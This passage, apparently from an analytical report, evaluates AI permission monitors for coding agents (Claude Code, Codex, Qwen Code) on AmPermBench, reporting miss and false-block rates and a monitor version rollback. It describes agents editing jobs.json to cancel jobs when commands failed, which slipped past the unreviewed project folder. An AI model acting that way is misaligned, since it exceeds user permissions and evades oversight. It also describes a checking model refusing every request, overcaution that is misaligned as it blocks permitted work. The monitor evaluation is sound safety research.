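Balanced accuracy is more informative than F1 here. The monitor's balanced accuracy of 0.50 means that it blocked authorised and unauthorised actions at about the same rate. Its F1 of 0.28 is well below block-all's 0.72, but block-all scores that high because 56% of the actions were dangerous.

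The 93 unreviewed actions were edits to files inside the project folder, which Anthropic exempts from review because users can check them through version control. In AmPermBench, however, the project folder contained files such as jobs.json, which represented the state of the cluster. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file instead. Such edits account for 49 of the 78 misses in the tasks about deleting stored files.

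Whether to count these 51 misses depends on the purpose of the score. They matter to users, who suffer the harm whichever tool the agent used. But an engineer who wants to improve the classifier should leave them out, since no change to its prompt could affect them. Leaving them out doesn't make the classifier look much better, because the hit rate and the false-block rate both rise and balanced accuracy stays near 0.5.

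The classifier blocked more often when the stakes were higher, but it did not get any better at choosing what to block. When Ji and colleagues moved the tasks from a low-impact environment to a high-impact one, the hit rate rose from 12% to 25%, while the false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%.

The monitor made little difference overall. Agents completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks. The safe completion rate rose most for restarting services, from 43.8% to 59.4%, and fell slightly for deleting stored files.

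The miss rate of 81% has a 95% interval of 74% to 87%, which accounts for the similarity between actions from the same request. Claude Opus labelled the actions with the help of the answer key, and a person agreed with 44 of 50 labels. These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. But the results do show that the 17% is of little use to an operator whose agents handle this kind of work.

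### Later versions and missing rules

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated AmPermBench with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. Each monitor reviewed its own agent's actions.

| Monitor | Misses | False blocks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.311 | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 0.55 |
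| Codex 0.164.0 | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 0.48 |
| Qwen Code 0.26.1 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 0.45 |

The 54% miss rate that Yang and colleagues report for Claude Code should be compared with the earlier 70%, not the earlier 81%, because they counted only actions that reached the monitor. The 54% is based on 24 dangerous actions, so its interval runs from about 35% to 72%. Two repeat reviews of the same actions gave 10 and 16 misses instead of 13. The classifier may have improved, but these results aren't enough to establish that it did.

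When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 dangerous actions to 1. But Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, false blocks rose from 23 (10%) to 134 (60%). Combining the two sets of actions gives a d′ of about 1.5 with either model, while c falls from 0.5 to −1.0. An evaluator who tested only the dangerous actions would have recommended Opus 5.5 without seeing the rise in false blocks.

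The answer key is also a problem, because Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in their runs broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in earlier tool outputs. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying whose, but the key permits deleting only the user's own. Ji and colleagues describe the key as a mechanical application of the limits in the request. That description can't be right for cases like this one, where the request doesn't state the limit.

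A cautious monitor could still block such an action because the request is vague. But the harmless actions in the test came from equally vague requests, so this policy would also produce false blocks. A monitor that lacks the information needed to tell harmful actions from harmless ones should have a balanced accuracy near 0.5.

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the monitors judge the same actions again. One added rule, for example, was that the agent may delete only files owned by Alex in the development environment.

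| Monitor | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell in all three products, so this improvement came from better discrimination. Claude Code's d′ rose from about −0.2 to 3.5. This gain is a best case, since the added rules came from the answer key and few users would describe their permissions so completely. Agents also behaved better with the rules, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs, so the monitors had nothing to catch.

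In Codex's remaining misses, by contrast, the reviewer had usually identified the action as unauthorised but allowed it because the damage seemed limited. The reviewer rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the added rules, it gave 76 of the 84 forbidden actions a low authorisation rating. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. OpenAI might defend these approvals as a sensible weighting of missed dangers against false blocks, but AmPermBench counts them as misses.

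### Checks that users switch off

A stricter monitor protects users only if they keep it switched on. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. In addition, Anthropic found that 5% of active command-line users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed all commands for an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any code. In manual mode, dangerous commands covered by these permissions run without a prompt, so they don't appear in any count of what reviewers miss.

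The two stages of auto mode illustrate how overblocking can reduce safety. The filter alone catches 93.4% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for both stages, but it makes about 21 times as many false blocks. If a share $s$ of users turned the filter off in frustration and their agents then ran unchecked, the overall hit rate would be

$$(1-s) \times 93.4\%$$

This falls below 83% once $s$ exceeds 11%, assuming that everyone keeps the milder monitor and that those who leave face the same dangers as those who stay.

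Neither company has published the share of users who switch a monitor off because of false blocks. The figures for bypassed checks and broad rules mostly reflect frustration with manual prompts, which interrupt people far more often than an automatic block does. An operator can still count how many users switch the monitor off because of false blocks, and a rise after an update would be a warning even if the hit rate had improved.

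Both products have ways to limit the damage. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, but restores them when the user leaves the mode. OpenAI advises users with too many reviews to add narrow exceptions, such as permission to run one project's tests, because a rule allowing every Python command would remove most of the protection.

OpenAI may have had to reverse a change to Codex in July 2026 because it caused overblocking. According to a personal blog post, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 changed the reviewer's prompt on 9 July, and Auto-review began to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. Four days later, according to a release note quoted in the post, OpenAI restored the earlier policy in version 0.144.2 after a "prompting regression".

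The quoted note doesn't mention false blocks, so the reason for the reversal is unconfirmed. The post cites the release notes of version 0.144.0 for the blocked pushes, but those notes are unlikely to describe a fault that users discovered after the release. Most of the user complaints the post lists are about a separate OpenAI classifier, which checks conversations for signs of hacking and has no role in approving actions.

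As the post argues, no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better than the old one, but tests would easily catch a fault of the kind it describes. If a new prompt blocked even 5% of authorised pushes, a test with 200 authorised pushes would produce about ten false blocks before the update reached any user.
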